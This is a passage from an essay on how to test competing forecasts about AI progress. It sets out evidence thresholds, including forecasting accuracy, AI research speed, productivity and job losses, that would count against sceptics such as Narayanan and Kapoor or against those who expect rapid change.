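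Narayanan and Kapoor's position is hard to refute quickly, because they accept rapid technical progress and allow decades for its effects. But some of their predictions can be checked sooner. They expected 2027 to look much like 2025, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters were still ahead of the best language model, but it extrapolated that models would match them around November 2026. A clear and lasting lead over good teams would refute the prediction, but matching individual forecasters would not.

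The following results would count against each side. The thresholds are judgments, and people should settle on their own before the results come in.

| | Against the critics | Against those who expect rapid change |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Expert reviewers regularly accept AI agents' papers on open-ended questions, and AI clearly beats teams of trained forecasters | By the end of 2028, AI research at the leading companies is no faster than in 2026, although compute has kept growing |
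| Social change | American productivity grows by more than 4 percent a year for five years, or a large occupation loses half its jobs to AI while its output rises | In 2030, people still use AI for less than 15 percent of working hours, although models can do far more |

More impressive mathematical results from AI would do little to settle the disagreements in this table, because both sides already expect AI to do well where answers are easy to check. Job losses alone would not settle much either. Narayanan and his colleagues examined companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers, and found that every one was under financial pressure for other reasons.

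The capability results may also become harder to interpret, since Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. If governments or companies deliberately slowed AI development, AI's failure to speed up research by 2028 would not show that forecasters had overrated the technology. Forecasters can reduce these problems by writing down in advance what they expect and who will judge it. Brooks does part of this in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, which makes predictions that run to January 2036. He scores them every New Year's Day, although he is his own judge.
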